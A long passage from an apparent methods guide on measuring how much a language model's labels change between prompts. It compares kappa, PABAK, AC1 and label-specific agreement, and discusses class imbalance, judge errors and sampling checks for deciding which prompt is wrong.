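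Each condition first needs several runs at the temperature the team will use in practice. Rane recommends at least three, including some with the requests in a different order. Bootstrapping whole messages, with all their labels, then gives a confidence interval for the excess. For free-text answers, which have no cross-table, *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) offers a similar test that converts each answer into a list of numbers and compares the distances between these lists.

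It takes more runs to show that the wording changed the label of one particular message. If the model is evenly split between two labels under both prompts, two runs of each have a 1 in 8 chance of giving one label both times under A and the other both times under C. With five runs of each, the chance of such a complete split falls to 1 in 512.

The team should also test the darkest cell on new items, because the largest of many noisy measurements is usually an overestimate. Suppose that 20 prompts label 500 items and every pair has a true disagreement rate of 10%. Each measured rate has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. If the 190 rates were independent, the highest would be nearly 14%. The overlap between pairs reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Using half the items to choose the pair and the other half to measure its disagreement avoids the problem.

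Finally, the same cells of the agreement matrix and the cross-table should stand out in a new sample. If prompt C sorts messages by a different rule, the new sample should again show many exchanges between "unclear" and "acceptable", and an excess of around four points. The team should repeat this check whenever it changes the model. Khan and colleagues ranked questions by how often the answers changed with the order of the options. For the smaller model, the original ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the ranking after compression to 8 bits, but only 0.20 with the ranking after compression to 4 bits.

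## What unequal class sizes do to the numbers

The same amount of disagreement can look mild or severe depending on how common the labels are. Suppose that a team runs two prompts on 1,000 messages, and each prompt calls half of them violating:

| | Second: violating | Second: acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| First: violating | 450 | 50 |
| First: acceptable | 50 | 450 |

On another 1,000 messages, two prompts each flag only 55:

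| | Second: violating | Second: acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| First: violating | 5 | 50 |
| First: acceptable | 50 | 895 |

Both pairs of prompts agree on 900 messages (90%), but Cohen's kappa is 0.80 for the balanced table and 0.04 for the rare-label table. Kappa measures only the agreement beyond what the label totals would produce by chance. Chance alone would produce 50% agreement in the balanced table and 89.6% in the rare-label table, so 90% agreement is barely better than chance there.

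Statisticians have proposed several measures for such cases. The *prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa*, or PABAK, keeps kappa's formula but sets the chance agreement to 1/K, where K is the number of labels. With two labels, this simplifies to

PABAK = 2 p_o − 1

where p_o is the observed agreement. *AC1*, which the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed, also keeps kappa's formula. If p is the average share of messages that the two prompts flag, it sets the chance agreement to 2p(1 − p). For K labels, *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives the chance agreement as the sum of p_i(1 − p_i) over all labels, divided by K − 1.

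*Label-specific agreement* gives one number per label:

agreement on label i = 2 n_ii / (row total of i + column total of i)

The results for the two tables are:

| Measure | Balanced table | Rare-label table |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Agreement on "violating" | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Agreement on "acceptable" | 0.90 | 0.95 |

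### Is the low kappa a paradox?

In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti called the combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox. Gwet's *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008) illustrates it with two raters who looked for a trait in 125 people. Both found it in 118 people, and they disagreed about the other seven. They agreed 94.4% of the time, but kappa is −0.02, which Gwet considers the opposite of what one would expect.

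His argument is that kappa changes even when the raters don't. Suppose that each prompt labels 95% of violating messages and 95% of acceptable messages correctly, and that the two prompts make their errors independently. They then agree on 90.5% of the messages however common violations are. Kappa still falls as violations become rarer:

| Truly violating | Agreement rate | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on "violating" |
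|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 90.5% | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.19 |

Defenders of kappa can accept every number in this table. When 1% of the messages are violations, each prompt flags 5.9% of all messages, and only about one flag in six is correct. The false alarms mostly fall on different messages, so the two sets of flags have little in common. Kappa measures how closely the raters' labels match on a particular collection, whereas Gwet wants a measure of how well the raters work. Gwet acknowledges that the agreement rate also depends on prevalence unless each prompt is equally accurate on violations and non-violations.

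Kappa and label-specific agreement are closely linked. If two prompts flag the same share p of the messages, and s is their agreement on the flagged label, then

kappa = (s − p) / (1 − p)

In the rare-label table, s is 0.091 and p is 0.055, which gives a kappa of 0.04. Kappa is low because the prompts rarely flag the same messages. They share only five flags, and unrelated prompts would share three.

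The UCSF teaching text *Reliability and measurement error* gives a more extreme example, in which two radiologists each call five of 200 X-rays abnormal but never the same one. They agree on 95% of the X-rays, and AC1 is also 0.95. Kappa is −0.03, a more useful warning for anyone relying on these radiologists to find abnormalities.

Feinstein and Cicchetti also described a second paradox, in which kappa rises when two raters use the labels in different amounts. Byrt, Bishop and Carlin separated the two effects in 1993. *Kappa Variations*, a set of statistical notes, presents their adjusted versions of kappa. Their *prevalence index*, PI, is the difference between the two diagonal cells as a share of all items, and their *bias index*, BI, is the difference between the two off-diagonal cells. For two labels,

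kappa = (PABAK − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²)

Kappa equals PABAK when both indices are zero, hence the name. In the rare-label table, PI is −0.89 and BI is 0. If all 100 disagreements went in one direction, with the first prompt flagging 105 messages and the second flagging only five of those, BI would rise to 0.1 and kappa would double from 0.04 to 0.08.

Kappa can increase when two prompts differ more in how much they flag, because they would share fewer flags by chance. Unrelated prompts with totals of 105 and 5 would share only about half a flag on average, rather than three, so five shared flags are stronger evidence that the prompts respond to the same content. This increase makes sense for a measure of association, but not for a measure of how interchangeable two prompts are.

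### What AC1 counts as chance

Kappa calculates chance agreement as if both prompts labeled every message without regard to its content, while keeping their own label totals. Gwet assumes instead that a rater is certain about some items and guesses on the rest. A guess is equally likely to be either label, so when at least one rater guesses, the two agree half the time. The share of items that involve a guess is unknown, so Gwet approximates it by 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when the labels divide evenly and close to 0 when one label dominates. Chance agreement is half of this share, or 2p(1 − p).

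For the rare-label table, the approximation implies a guess on 21% of the messages, which fits the observed disagreement of 10%. For the balanced table, it implies a guess on every message, so the prompts would agree on only half of the messages, but they agree on 90%. Under Gwet's assumptions, 10% disagreement means that about 20% of the messages involved a guess, whatever the label totals. The value that AC1 is meant to estimate would be 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 in both tables, and anyone could calculate it from the agreement rate alone. AC1 is close to this value in the rare-label table and too low in the balanced one. Gwet claims accuracy for AC1 mainly where a trait is very rare or very common.

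Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that 2p(1 − p) is also the rate at which two unrelated raters with the same totals would *disagree*. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, and for a fixed agreement rate it rises as one label becomes rarer. If two raters each call 90% of the items positive, they can disagree on at most 20% of them. Even then, AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

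For prompt A and the faulty prompt that always answers "acceptable", kappa is 0, but PABAK is 0.85 and AC1 is 0.89. A team that saw only PABAK and AC1 could miss that the faulty prompt's answers had nothing to do with the messages.

Vach and Gerke also object to applying kappa's verbal scale, with terms such as "substantial", to AC1. AC1 is usually higher than kappa, so the same words describe much weaker agreement when applied to AC1. They trace the practice to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), which compared the two measures on personality disorder diagnoses in 67 patients. Vach and Gerke leave open whether AC1 could be useful with its own scale. They consider the complaints about kappa exaggerated, since any reasonable measure has to depend on prevalence.

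### Which measure fits which question

Much of the dispute disappears once a team decides what it wants to know:

| Question | Measure | Rare-label table |
|---|---|---|
| How many labels would stay the same if we switched prompts? | Agreement rate | 90% |
| How far is that above the agreement of coin tosses? | PABAK | 0.80 |
| If one prompt flags a message, how likely is the other to flag it? | Agreement on "violating" | 0.09 |
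| Do the prompts match better than unrelated labels with the same totals? | Kappa | 0.04 |
| How well do they agree if disagreements come from guesses by coin toss? | AC1 | 0.89 |

PABAK is the agreement rate on a different scale, so it adds no information. Gwet calls it the G-index. Xie (2013), who prefers AC1 to kappa, calls it S and uses it for comparison.

De Vet and colleagues generally prefer absolute measures, but they consider a relative measure such as kappa suitable for screening, where the question is whether a test can find the few abnormal cases in a large population. A moderation team looking for rare violations is in much the same position, though the people whose messages it removes may care more about the plain rate.

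Kappa is also useful to researchers who want to relate the labels to something else, such as whether violating messages get more replies. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* connects kappa to how much labelling errors weaken such a relationship. If two prompts are equally good, make unrelated errors and flag equal shares, the observed correlation is roughly the true correlation times the square root of kappa. A true correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.45 with labels from the balanced table and as 0.10 with labels from the rare-label table, even though both tables have 90% agreement. Two prompts for the same model probably share some errors, though, which would make the real loss greater than kappa suggests.

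### The ceiling on kappa

Two prompts that flag different numbers of messages can't agree on everything. Suppose that one flags 5% and the other 20%. At best, every message that the first prompt flags is also among those that the second flags, and they agree on 85%. Chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.80 = 77%, so the highest possible kappa is

(0.85 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77) = 0.35

The highest possible agreement between two prompts is the sum of the smaller of their two shares for each label, which equals 1 minus the quantity disagreement. For prompts A and B in the moderation example, this maximum is 96.5%, which limits kappa to 0.77. Prompts A and C have equal totals, so their kappa could reach 1. The two pairs have almost the same kappa, 0.63 and 0.64, but A and B are much closer to their limit.

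Klein and colleagues describe the same limit for error consistency, which applies kappa to whether answers are right or wrong. Two classifiers with accuracies of 95% and 80% can't score above 0.35 even if they share as many errors as possible. In earlier comparisons of image-recognition models with people, their accuracies often differed greatly. Pairs of people had more similar accuracies, so one would expect them to score higher even before looking at which pictures they got wrong.

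Dividing kappa by its ceiling doesn't solve the problem. If one prompt flags 105 messages and the other flags only five, all among those 105, kappa is already as high as the totals allow, so the adjusted score would be 1 even though the prompts disagree on 100 messages. Reporting the ceiling next to kappa is better. Flight and Julious (2015), in *The disagreeable behaviour of the kappa statistic*, recommend considering the ceiling together with the agreement rate and PABAK.

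### When one condition uses only one label

If a condition gives every item the same label, its agreement with another condition is the share of items to which the other condition gives that label. Chance agreement equals that share, so kappa is 0 however high the agreement is. If both conditions always use the same single label, the formula becomes 0/0 and kappa is undefined.

In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) describe such a case at the bank Nubank. Seven language models judged whether a support agent had mishandled the reissue of a bank card. The conditions here are the models, which all received the same prompt. With a short handwritten prompt, kappa between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini was 0.00, and GPT-4.1-mini had given every test conversation the same label.

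The conversations themselves were almost evenly divided, with 49% in the smaller class, so kappa can fall sharply on balanced data when one condition's labels are unbalanced. Gupta and colleagues then used a program that rewrote the prompt in response to errors and human explanations. Kappa between the two models rose to 0.745, and between GPT-5 and o3 it reached 0.950. They attribute the earlier low agreement to the ambiguity of the original prompt.

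They also report that GPT-4.1-mini was 77.8% accurate on the same task with the handwritten prompt, which is hard to reconcile with this account. A model that always gives the same answer would be right only about half the time on these conversations, so the two analyses probably differed.

A kappa of 0 can mean that two conditions use both labels but match no better than chance, or that one of them always gives the same label. The label totals show which case applies. In an agreement matrix of kappas, a condition with only one label produces a row of exact zeros, apart from any undefined values. A team that sees such a row should check the prompt, the parser and the raw answers before drawing conclusions about the model.

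### Misleading cells

When class sizes are unequal, the raw counts in a cross-table also make common labels look the most confused, because those labels have more items that can change. Murin counted how often each of the 47 tags for the reason for hospital admission was involved in a disagreement between prompts. Across 6,500 notes, this count had a rank correlation of 0.92 with how often the prompts used the tag, so ranking the tags by disagreements would mostly rank them by how common they are.

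Dividing each tag's disagreements by its frequency gives a disagreement rate, which was still much higher for catch-all tags such as "other" than for sharply defined conditions such as diabetic ketoacidosis. Catch-all tags therefore seem to produce disagreements because they are vague, as well as because they are common. With the larger model, this rate fell from 57% to 24% for "other" neurological problems and from 46% to 24% for "other" digestive ones. The rate didn't fall for "other" heart problems or "other" injuries.

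Analysts can correct for class size by dividing each cell by its row total or its column total. The two corrections can suggest different things, as some of the changes between prompts A and B show:

| A's label → B's label | Messages | Share of A's label | Share of B's label | Observed / expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear → acceptable | 38 | 63% | 4% | 0.7 |
| Acceptable → unclear | 5 | 0.6% | 17% | 0.2 |
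| Violating → unclear | 5 | 13% | 17% | 4.2 |
| Violating → acceptable | 5 | 13% | 0.5% | 0.1 |

The "unclear" label looks very unstable by rows, since 38 of the 60 messages that A calls unclear become "acceptable" under B. Only five of A's 900 acceptable messages become "unclear". The label looks fairly reliable by columns, because A also calls 20 of B's 30 unclear messages unclear. B applies the label to half as many messages as A does, so a moderator who gets B's queue instead of A's would mainly notice the missing messages, which only the row percentages make obvious.

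Label-specific agreement combines both directions. For A and B, it is 0.80 on "violating", 0.44 on "unclear" and 0.97 on "acceptable". For A and C, it is 0.70, 0.55 and 0.97. The two pairs have almost the same kappa, but B matches A better on violations and C matches A better on unclear messages.

Percentages can also show a problem that the overall agreement rate hides. Murin's prompts agreed on patients' mental status in 95% to 97% of the notes. But the questionnaire prompt produced "intact" for a sizeable share of the notes where the prompt that asked for quotations produced "not documented". Anyone studying which hospitals fail to record mental status would get different results from the two prompts.

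Row percentages give too much weight to very small rows. If prompt A gives a label to two items and prompt B changes one of them, the row shows 50% disagreement, the same as a row in which 300 of 600 labels change. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 99% for the small row and from 46% to 54% for the large one. Printing the row total beside each percentage helps readers see the difference.

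The last column of the table compares each count with the number expected if the labels were unrelated, which is the row total times the column total, divided by the number of items. For "violating" under A and "unclear" under B, the expected number is 40 × 30 / 1,000 = 1.2 messages, and the actual count is five, or 4.2 times as many. This ratio suggests that the definitions may not clearly separate the two labels, but it is very imprecise because it is based on only five messages. The 38 messages that change from "unclear" to "acceptable" matter more for planning the moderators' workload.

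A ratio can be below 1 even when two labels are confused fairly often. When prompts agree on most items, the diagonal holds most of the counts, so the other cells hold fewer than expected. Chetvergov and colleagues avoid this by shuffling only the wrong answers, which compares each confusion with other confusions.

### Labels with few items

Murin leaves a flag out of his median kappas if the three prompts together produced fewer than ten "yes" answers. He argues that with so few positive answers, kappa depends mostly on chance variation in how often the label appears. When he compared the two models on 1,500 notes, this rule excluded one of the 17 flags, the absence of social support.

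Ten answers from three prompts is a low threshold, because four notes can be enough to pass it. If two prompts produce "yes" for the same four notes and the third produces it for only three of those, kappa between the third prompt and either of the others drops from 1 to 0.86. A higher threshold would remove more noise but also more of the rare labels, which may be the ones a hospital or a moderation team cares about most. Keeping these labels and showing how uncertain their values are is more informative.

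For the balanced table, a 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from about 0.76 to 0.84. For the rare-label table it runs from about −0.04 to 0.12, so 1,000 messages aren't enough to show whether the prompts share the rare label more often than chance would predict. The bootstrap, which recalculates kappa on resampled items, works poorly with very rare labels. If a prompt uses a label on only two of 1,000 messages, about 14% of the resamples contain neither message. If there were only two labels, the prompt has just one left in those resamples, and kappa becomes 0 or undefined. Klein and colleagues say this is why small samples give values that are too low when a classifier is almost always right or almost always wrong.

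More rare items would help, but a team doesn't have to label a huge random sample under every prompt. Suppose that it has 100,000 messages, and that prompt A flags 5,500 of them. It can run prompt B on 500 flagged messages and 500 unflagged ones, both chosen at random. Suppose that B flags 45 of the first group and 26 of the second. Each message in the first group represents 11 messages, and each one in the second represents 189:

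| | B: violating | B: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: violating | 495 | 5,005 | 5,500 |
| A: acceptable | 4,914 | 89,586 | 94,500 |

The weighted estimate of the agreement rate is 90.1%. Without the weights, it would be 52%, because flagged messages are heavily overrepresented in the sample. The estimate that B repeats 9% of A's flags has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 7.6 points in a random sample of 1,000. But the sample has fewer unflagged messages, so the team's estimate of how often B flags messages that A doesn't is less precise. To compute any confidence interval, the team also has to resample the two groups separately and keep the weights.

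### Kappas from different collections

The class balance of a collection can change kappa more than the choice of prompt does. Suppose two prompts are each right 95% of the time on both safe and unsafe posts, with independent errors. On the two Bluesky collections of Majumdar and colleagues, their kappa would be 0.31 for the random posts (2.7% unsafe) and 0.70 for the already labelled ones (83.7% unsafe). A researcher comparing the two values might conclude that the prompts were more consistent on the labelled posts, although each prompt was equally likely to err on any post in either collection.

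The same problem arises within a study if its questions have different label totals. Murin therefore warns against ranking the flags by how much merging "no" with "not documented" changed their kappas, since the same confusion could change one flag's kappa much more than another's.

Comparisons within one agreement matrix are safer, because all the prompts label the same items and so the true class shares are the same. The prompts' label totals can still differ, so the ceiling can too. To compare two collections, a team can reweight both to a common mix of items, but this requires the correct labels or a good substitute for them. Without either, the team should report the results separately, each with its label totals.

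### What to report, and what would settle the choice

The cross-table itself, with its counts and totals, is the most useful thing to publish, since readers can calculate any of these measures from it. Twenty prompts produce too many tables for the main text, but the labels can go into a data file. The text should give the agreement rate next to the rerun baseline, the agreement on each label that matters, and kappa with its confidence interval and ceiling. PABAK is unnecessary if the agreement rate is reported. AC1 should be included only if there is reason to think that some labels are guesses of the kind its formula assumes.

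Whether a rare violation matters more than a common acceptable message depends on what the labels are for, and can't be calculated with a formula. A team should choose its main measure before it sees which one makes the prompts look better. If missing a violation is the worst mistake, the main measure should be agreement on "violating".

The dispute over chance is partly empirical, and it is easier to study with language models than with human raters. Gwet could only approximate how often a person guesses, but a team can run each prompt many times and see which labels change. If the unstable messages divide about evenly between the labels, AC1's coin toss describes them reasonably well. If they mostly get the common label, AC1's assumption is wrong. Kappa assumes that the labels have nothing to do with the content of any message, which would be wrong in either case, although kappa can still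 serve as a reference point. If two prompts each give the same labels on every run but still disagree with each other, their disagreement doesn't come from guessing, so neither correction for chance describes its cause.

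## What a disagreement between prompts is evidence of

Suppose the moderation team has ruled out rerun noise and still finds 38 messages that the model labels "unclear" under prompt A and "acceptable" under prompt B. The change of prompt must have caused this, but there are several possible explanations. B may define "unclear" more narrowly than A, or not define it at all. The border between the two labels may be vague under both prompts, or the messages may be open to two readings. The program that reads the answers may be finding the word "acceptable" inside "unacceptable". Or the model may have a fault, such as a tendency to choose the last label in the list. The cross-table can look the same in all of these cases, so the team has to change one thing at a time to tell them apart.

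### Prompts that ask different questions

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* compares two similar ways of asking whether an answer is a hallucination. Three small models answered 300 general-knowledge questions, and a person marked which of the 900 answers were hallucinations, meaning they contradicted the reference answer or contained a false detail. Seven language models then judged the same answers. One prompt asked about *faithfulness* and counted any claim the reference answer didn't support as a hallucination. Another asked about *factual correctness* and allowed true additions. If the reference answer is that the sky is blue and a model correctly adds that the shade is cerulean, its answer is a hallucination under the faithfulness prompt but not under the correctness prompt.

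With GPT-5-mini as the judge, switching from a faithfulness prompt to a correctness prompt raised kappa with the human labels by 0.226, 0.272 and 0.432 on the three models' answers. McNemar's test of which prompt was right more often gave p < 0.0001 each time. A longer correctness prompt with extra rules changed kappa by at most 0.02, which was not significant.

The correctness prompt also had a different layout, with a list of decision steps. The researchers therefore wrote a terse and a structured version of each question and ran all four prompts on the 900 answers:

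| What changed | What stayed the same | Labels that differ | Kappa with the human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness → correctness | Terse layout | 29.6% | 0.409 → 0.714 |
| Faithfulness → correctness | Structured layout | 34.2% | 0.305 → 0.739 |
| Terse → structured | Correctness question | 4.3% | 0.714 → 0.739 |
| Terse → structured | Faithfulness question | 9.9% | 0.409 → 0.305 |

Changing the question changed about a third of the labels, far more than changing the layout did. Part of the layout effect is probably random variation between runs. Two of the prompts ran in both experiments, and their error counts imply that at least 1.7% of one prompt's labels and 1.1% of the other's changed between the runs.

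To test whether the faithfulness prompt flags correct answers because of true additions, the researchers also cut those additions from the answers. The share of correct answers that the prompt flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%, so the additions explain more than half of these flags but not all of them.

The moderation team could copy A's definition of "unclear" into prompt B and leave the rest of B unchanged. If the number of messages on which the prompts disagree then falls from 38 to about the number that a rerun would change, the definition caused the disagreement.

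A low disagreement rate between two prompts may also mean that the model ignored a difference between their instructions. Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of the 300 answers that Mistral 7B wrote, while Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 163, close to the human total of 153. Claude's labels under this prompt also agreed strongly with other judges' labels under the correctness prompt. Claude seems to have accepted true additions even though it was instructed to use only the reference answer.

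### Prompts that leave too much open

Other prompts barely state a question. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) compared ten minimal prompts, which contained no instructions, with ten that described the task and named the permitted labels. They tested three Llama models on film reviews, news articles and MMLU, the multiple-choice test. With the fuller prompts, Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on film reviews rose from 69% to 85%, and the standard deviation across prompts fell from 7.3 to 4.3 points. On MMLU, its accuracy rose from 44% to 57%, and the standard deviation fell from 14.4 to 0.6 points.

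Fuller prompts did not always help. On film reviews, the smaller Llama 3.2 did worse with them (78% against 83%), and its standard deviation more than doubled. On news articles, all three models did worse. These models had no instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions, and few people would use such models for labelling today.

The standard deviations also measure variation in accuracy, not in the labels. The study therefore supports the claim that vague prompts make accuracy less stable, but it doesn't report how much of the disagreement between individual labels is due to vague prompts.

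Very low probabilities for all the permitted labels are one sign of a vague prompt. With the minimal prompts, Llama 3.1 gave the four news labels a combined probability of less than 0.1%. The software still chose the most probable of the four, so the label depended on small differences in probability between answers that the model would almost never have written. Across prompts, the correlation between these probabilities and accuracy was 0.76 for Llama 3.1, but only 0.34 for Llama 2.

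If adding solved examples makes two prompts agree, the prompts had probably left the task too open. This check doesn't require access to the probabilities. With two examples per label, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 improved from 85% to 95% on film reviews under the minimal prompts, and the standard deviation fell from 4.0 to 0.4 points.

### Labels with unclear borders

A prompt can describe the task fully without making clear where one label ends and the next begins. In one of the political science tasks that Nakamura and colleagues repeated, coders had to decide whether parliamentary speeches used emotive language. The instructions didn't specify whether the customary thanks and praise counted, and the three human coders agreed no more often than they would have by chance.

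Rewriting the rule directly tests this explanation. Nakamura and colleagues did this for a task that classified US government documents by whether they dealt with an adversary's politics or with military matters. They added clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Krippendorff's alpha among the human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached an alpha of between 0.54 and 0.64 with the humans. Two older models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, agreed with the humans less than before, perhaps because the longer instructions were too complex for them.

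The human coders were the paper's authors, one of whom had written the new instructions, and they had already labelled the same texts once. Both facts may have raised their agreement. But the new instructions also helped paid crowd workers, who had no part in writing them. On 20 texts, the probability that two workers would give different labels fell by 13 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3 to 23).

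Rewriting the rule is a better test than merging the two labels, which removes the disagreements between them whatever the cause.

### Items that can be read two ways

Some texts get different labels even when the instructions are clear. Nakamura and colleagues tested whether prompts disagree mainly on such texts. They split their prompt into six parts, such as the definition, the classification rules and a request to reason step by step, then made 64 (2⁶) prompts by including or leaving out each part. Seven open models used every prompt to label 100 texts from each of 14 studies.

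For each text, the researchers calculated a score that is almost exactly the share of prompt pairs that disagree. Six of the seven models had clearly higher values on texts that had divided the human coders. In a separate test, each model labelled the texts ten times with one prompt at a temperature of 1. The table shows three of the models, with a range where the researchers reported two groups of studies separately:

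| Model | Prompt pairs that disagree: coders unanimous | Prompt pairs that disagree: coders divided | Labels that changed in ten runs: coders unanimous | Labels that changed in ten runs: coders divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4–6% | 17–18% | 11% | 41% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6–7% | 13–16% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 19–22% | 17–19% | 12% | 15% |

The reruns affect how to read the first two columns. If GPT-OSS changes its label at least once in ten runs on 41% of the divisive texts, two runs of the same prompt would disagree on 8% to 23% of them, depending on how evenly the ten labels split. Rerun noise at that temperature could explain half or even all of GPT-OSS's disagreement between prompts. It can't explain Gemma's, because two Gemma runs would disagree on at most about 1% of these texts.

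Ambiguity also leaves much of the disagreement unexplained. The three coders disagreed on 28% of the texts, and these texts account for about 59% of GPT-OSS's disagreement between prompts. The other 41% or so is on texts that all three coders labelled the same way. Half of the prompts left out the classification rules, so some of the divisive texts may have been hard to label mainly because the relevant rule was missing.

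The test for ambiguity is to have several people independently label the disputed items using the same instructions. If they still disagree after someone clarifies the rule, the item itself is probably ambiguous. Counting long sentences or vague words can't replace this test. Nakamura and colleagues tested six features of the texts, including length, rare words and hedging, and none significantly predicted disagreement between models.

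### The program or judge that reads the answers

A parser or a judge assigns the labels in a cross-table by interpreting the model's answers. Pecher and colleagues obtained labels from the same models by two methods. One compared the probabilities of the permitted labels, and the other searched the generated text for exactly one of them. For Llama 3.1 with the minimal prompts, accuracy on film reviews was 69% by the first method and 4% by the second, because the model usually continued the text without naming a label.

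Tests of honesty or flattery often use another language model to judge free-text answers, and the judge's errors then enter the table. Suppose that there are two labels, that the judge gives the wrong one with probability e, and that its errors are independent. If the answers under two prompts truly differ on a share d of the items, the observed disagreement is

observed = d + 2e(1 − e)(1 − 2d)

If a judge makes random errors 5% of the time, two prompts that never differ will appear to disagree on 9.5% of the items. The rerun baseline rises for the same reason, so subtracting it removes the added disagreement. The result is the true excess multiplied by (1 − 2e)², where e is the judge's error rate. Here that factor is 0.81, so the effect of the wording looks smaller than it is.

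Systematic judge errors are more dangerous because they can create an excess where none exists. Suppose that on the same 1,000 items, prompt A produces long answers and prompt B short ones, all of them honest, and the judge wrongly flags 15% of the long answers and 4% of the short ones as dishonest. If these errors are independent, about 144 items are flagged only under A and 34 only under B. McNemar's test would then show a highly significant but false shift towards dishonesty under A.

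Judges have more trouble with long answers. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, the three best judges disagreed with the human labels on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Some of these disagreements may be human mistakes, since long answers contain more claims to check.

The team can check whether the judge caused a disagreement by storing the model's answers and judging them again. Running the same judge twice on the stored answers measures its random errors. A different judge, or a person who reads the answers in one suspicious cell, can reveal systematic errors. If the disagreement in that cell disappears under a better judge, the original judge caused it.

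### Faults in the model

It is easier to show that the model is at fault after ruling out other explanations. One useful test is to give people the same reworded instructions, because a change that affects both people and models probably changes the task. *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) did this for two tasks, rating how offensive comments are and naming the emotion in a description of an event. Ten people labelled each item under each of ten wordings, and nobody saw more than one wording of a task. Five open models gave 100 answers per item and wording.

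The researchers measured how far each rewording moved the distribution of answers from the original. On the offensiveness task, reversing the order of the labels moved the models' answers by 0.18 to 0.48, while a small change to a conjunction moved them by only 0.03 to 0.10. People's answers moved by 0.32 when the order was reversed and 0.31 when the conjunction changed. Both human figures are high mainly because groups of ten differ a good deal by chance, but there is little sign that the order mattered more to people than the conjunction did. This suggests that the models' reaction to the order is at least partly a fault.

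In the paper's significance tests, people reacted to reversed label order on the offensiveness task and to misspelled labels on the emotion task, although the abstract says that typing errors and reversed label order affect people less than models. Eight of the 18 tests were significant at the 5% level. Only two had p-values below 0.001 and would be certain to survive a Bonferroni correction, and in both the rewording had replaced the labels themselves. Replacing the labels also changed the models' answers a lot, so disagreement after such a change is poor evidence of a fault in the model.

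Comparing several models is cheaper than recruiting people. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Llama-3-8B passed a test of six simple cases for the correctness prompt, but with the same prompt it missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations in Mistral's answers. The other six judges missed between 17 and 61. The prompt, the answers and the human labels were the same for all seven judges, so the difference must come from Llama.

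Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can also test whether it failed to recognise the right label or only failed to write it. Pecher and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called *linear probes*, to predict the correct label from the activity at each layer. In most cases, probes on the middle layers were highly accurate even with the minimal prompts, but accuracy fell in the last layers. This suggests that much of the problem lay in producing the answer. However, a probe can find information that the model doesn't use, and training one requires correct labels.

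### Agreement on the wrong label

These checks don't help with items on which the prompts agree, and those labels can also be wrong. The terse and structured faithfulness prompts gave the same label to 90.1% of the 900 answers. Measured against the human labels for factual correctness, they made 279 and 332 errors, respectively. Because there are only two possible labels, exactly one prompt is wrong whenever the two disagree, so these totals imply that both were wrong on 261 answers (29%). The two correctness prompts agreed on 95.7% of answers and were both wrong on only 102.

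Both pairs would look fairly consistent in an agreement matrix. Majority voting over the two faithfulness prompts and similar ones would keep most of the shared errors. Nakamura and colleagues also warn that voting can raise agreement by overriding a minority reading that was just as defensible.

Whether these 261 labels are errors depends on what the team wants to measure. Someone who checks summaries for unsupported claims might want the faithfulness labels. People who check a sample have to apply the team's intended definition, because they could agree with one another and still be answering the wrong question.

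### Finding out which prompt is wrong

A team can estimate each prompt's errors by checking some messages from every cell of the cross-table. Suppose that it has 10,000 messages with the same proportions as the 100 toxic and harmless messages in the earlier example. A person checks 100 messages from each cell, chosen at random, and the team scales up the results:

| Labels | Messages | Really toxic, of 100 checked | Estimated errors of A | Estimated errors of B |
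|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both toxic | 1,300 | 92 | 104 | 104 |
| A toxic, B harmless | 900 | 44 | 504 | 396 |
| A harmless, B toxic | 300 | 33 | 99 | 201 |
| Both harmless | 7,500 | 4 | 300 | 300 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 1,007 | 1,001 |

In the second row, for example, 56 of the 100 checked messages are harmless, so A is wrong on about 56% of the 900 messages (504) and B is wrong on the other 396.

The prompts are about equally accurate, but they make a different mix of errors. A wrongly flags about 608 harmless messages and misses 399 toxic ones, while B wrongly flags 305 and misses 696. A is the better choice for a team that most wants to catch toxic messages.

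The difference in accuracy depends only on the two rows where the prompts disagree, because in the other two both prompts are right or both are wrong. The 200 checks in those rows estimate the difference to within about 1.8 percentage points, compared with 3.4 points for 400 messages drawn at random from the whole collection. A team that just needs to choose between two prompts can therefore check only the messages where they disagree.

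To learn how accurate either prompt is, the team also has to check the diagonal, which contains about 404 shared errors in this example. The largest cell needs the most checks. Finding four toxic messages in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 10%, or 120 to 735 missed messages among the 7,500.

With three or more labels, the two prompts can disagree about a message and both be wrong, so the checker should choose from the full list of labels. The checker also shouldn't know which prompt gave which label, or which messages the prompts disagreed about.

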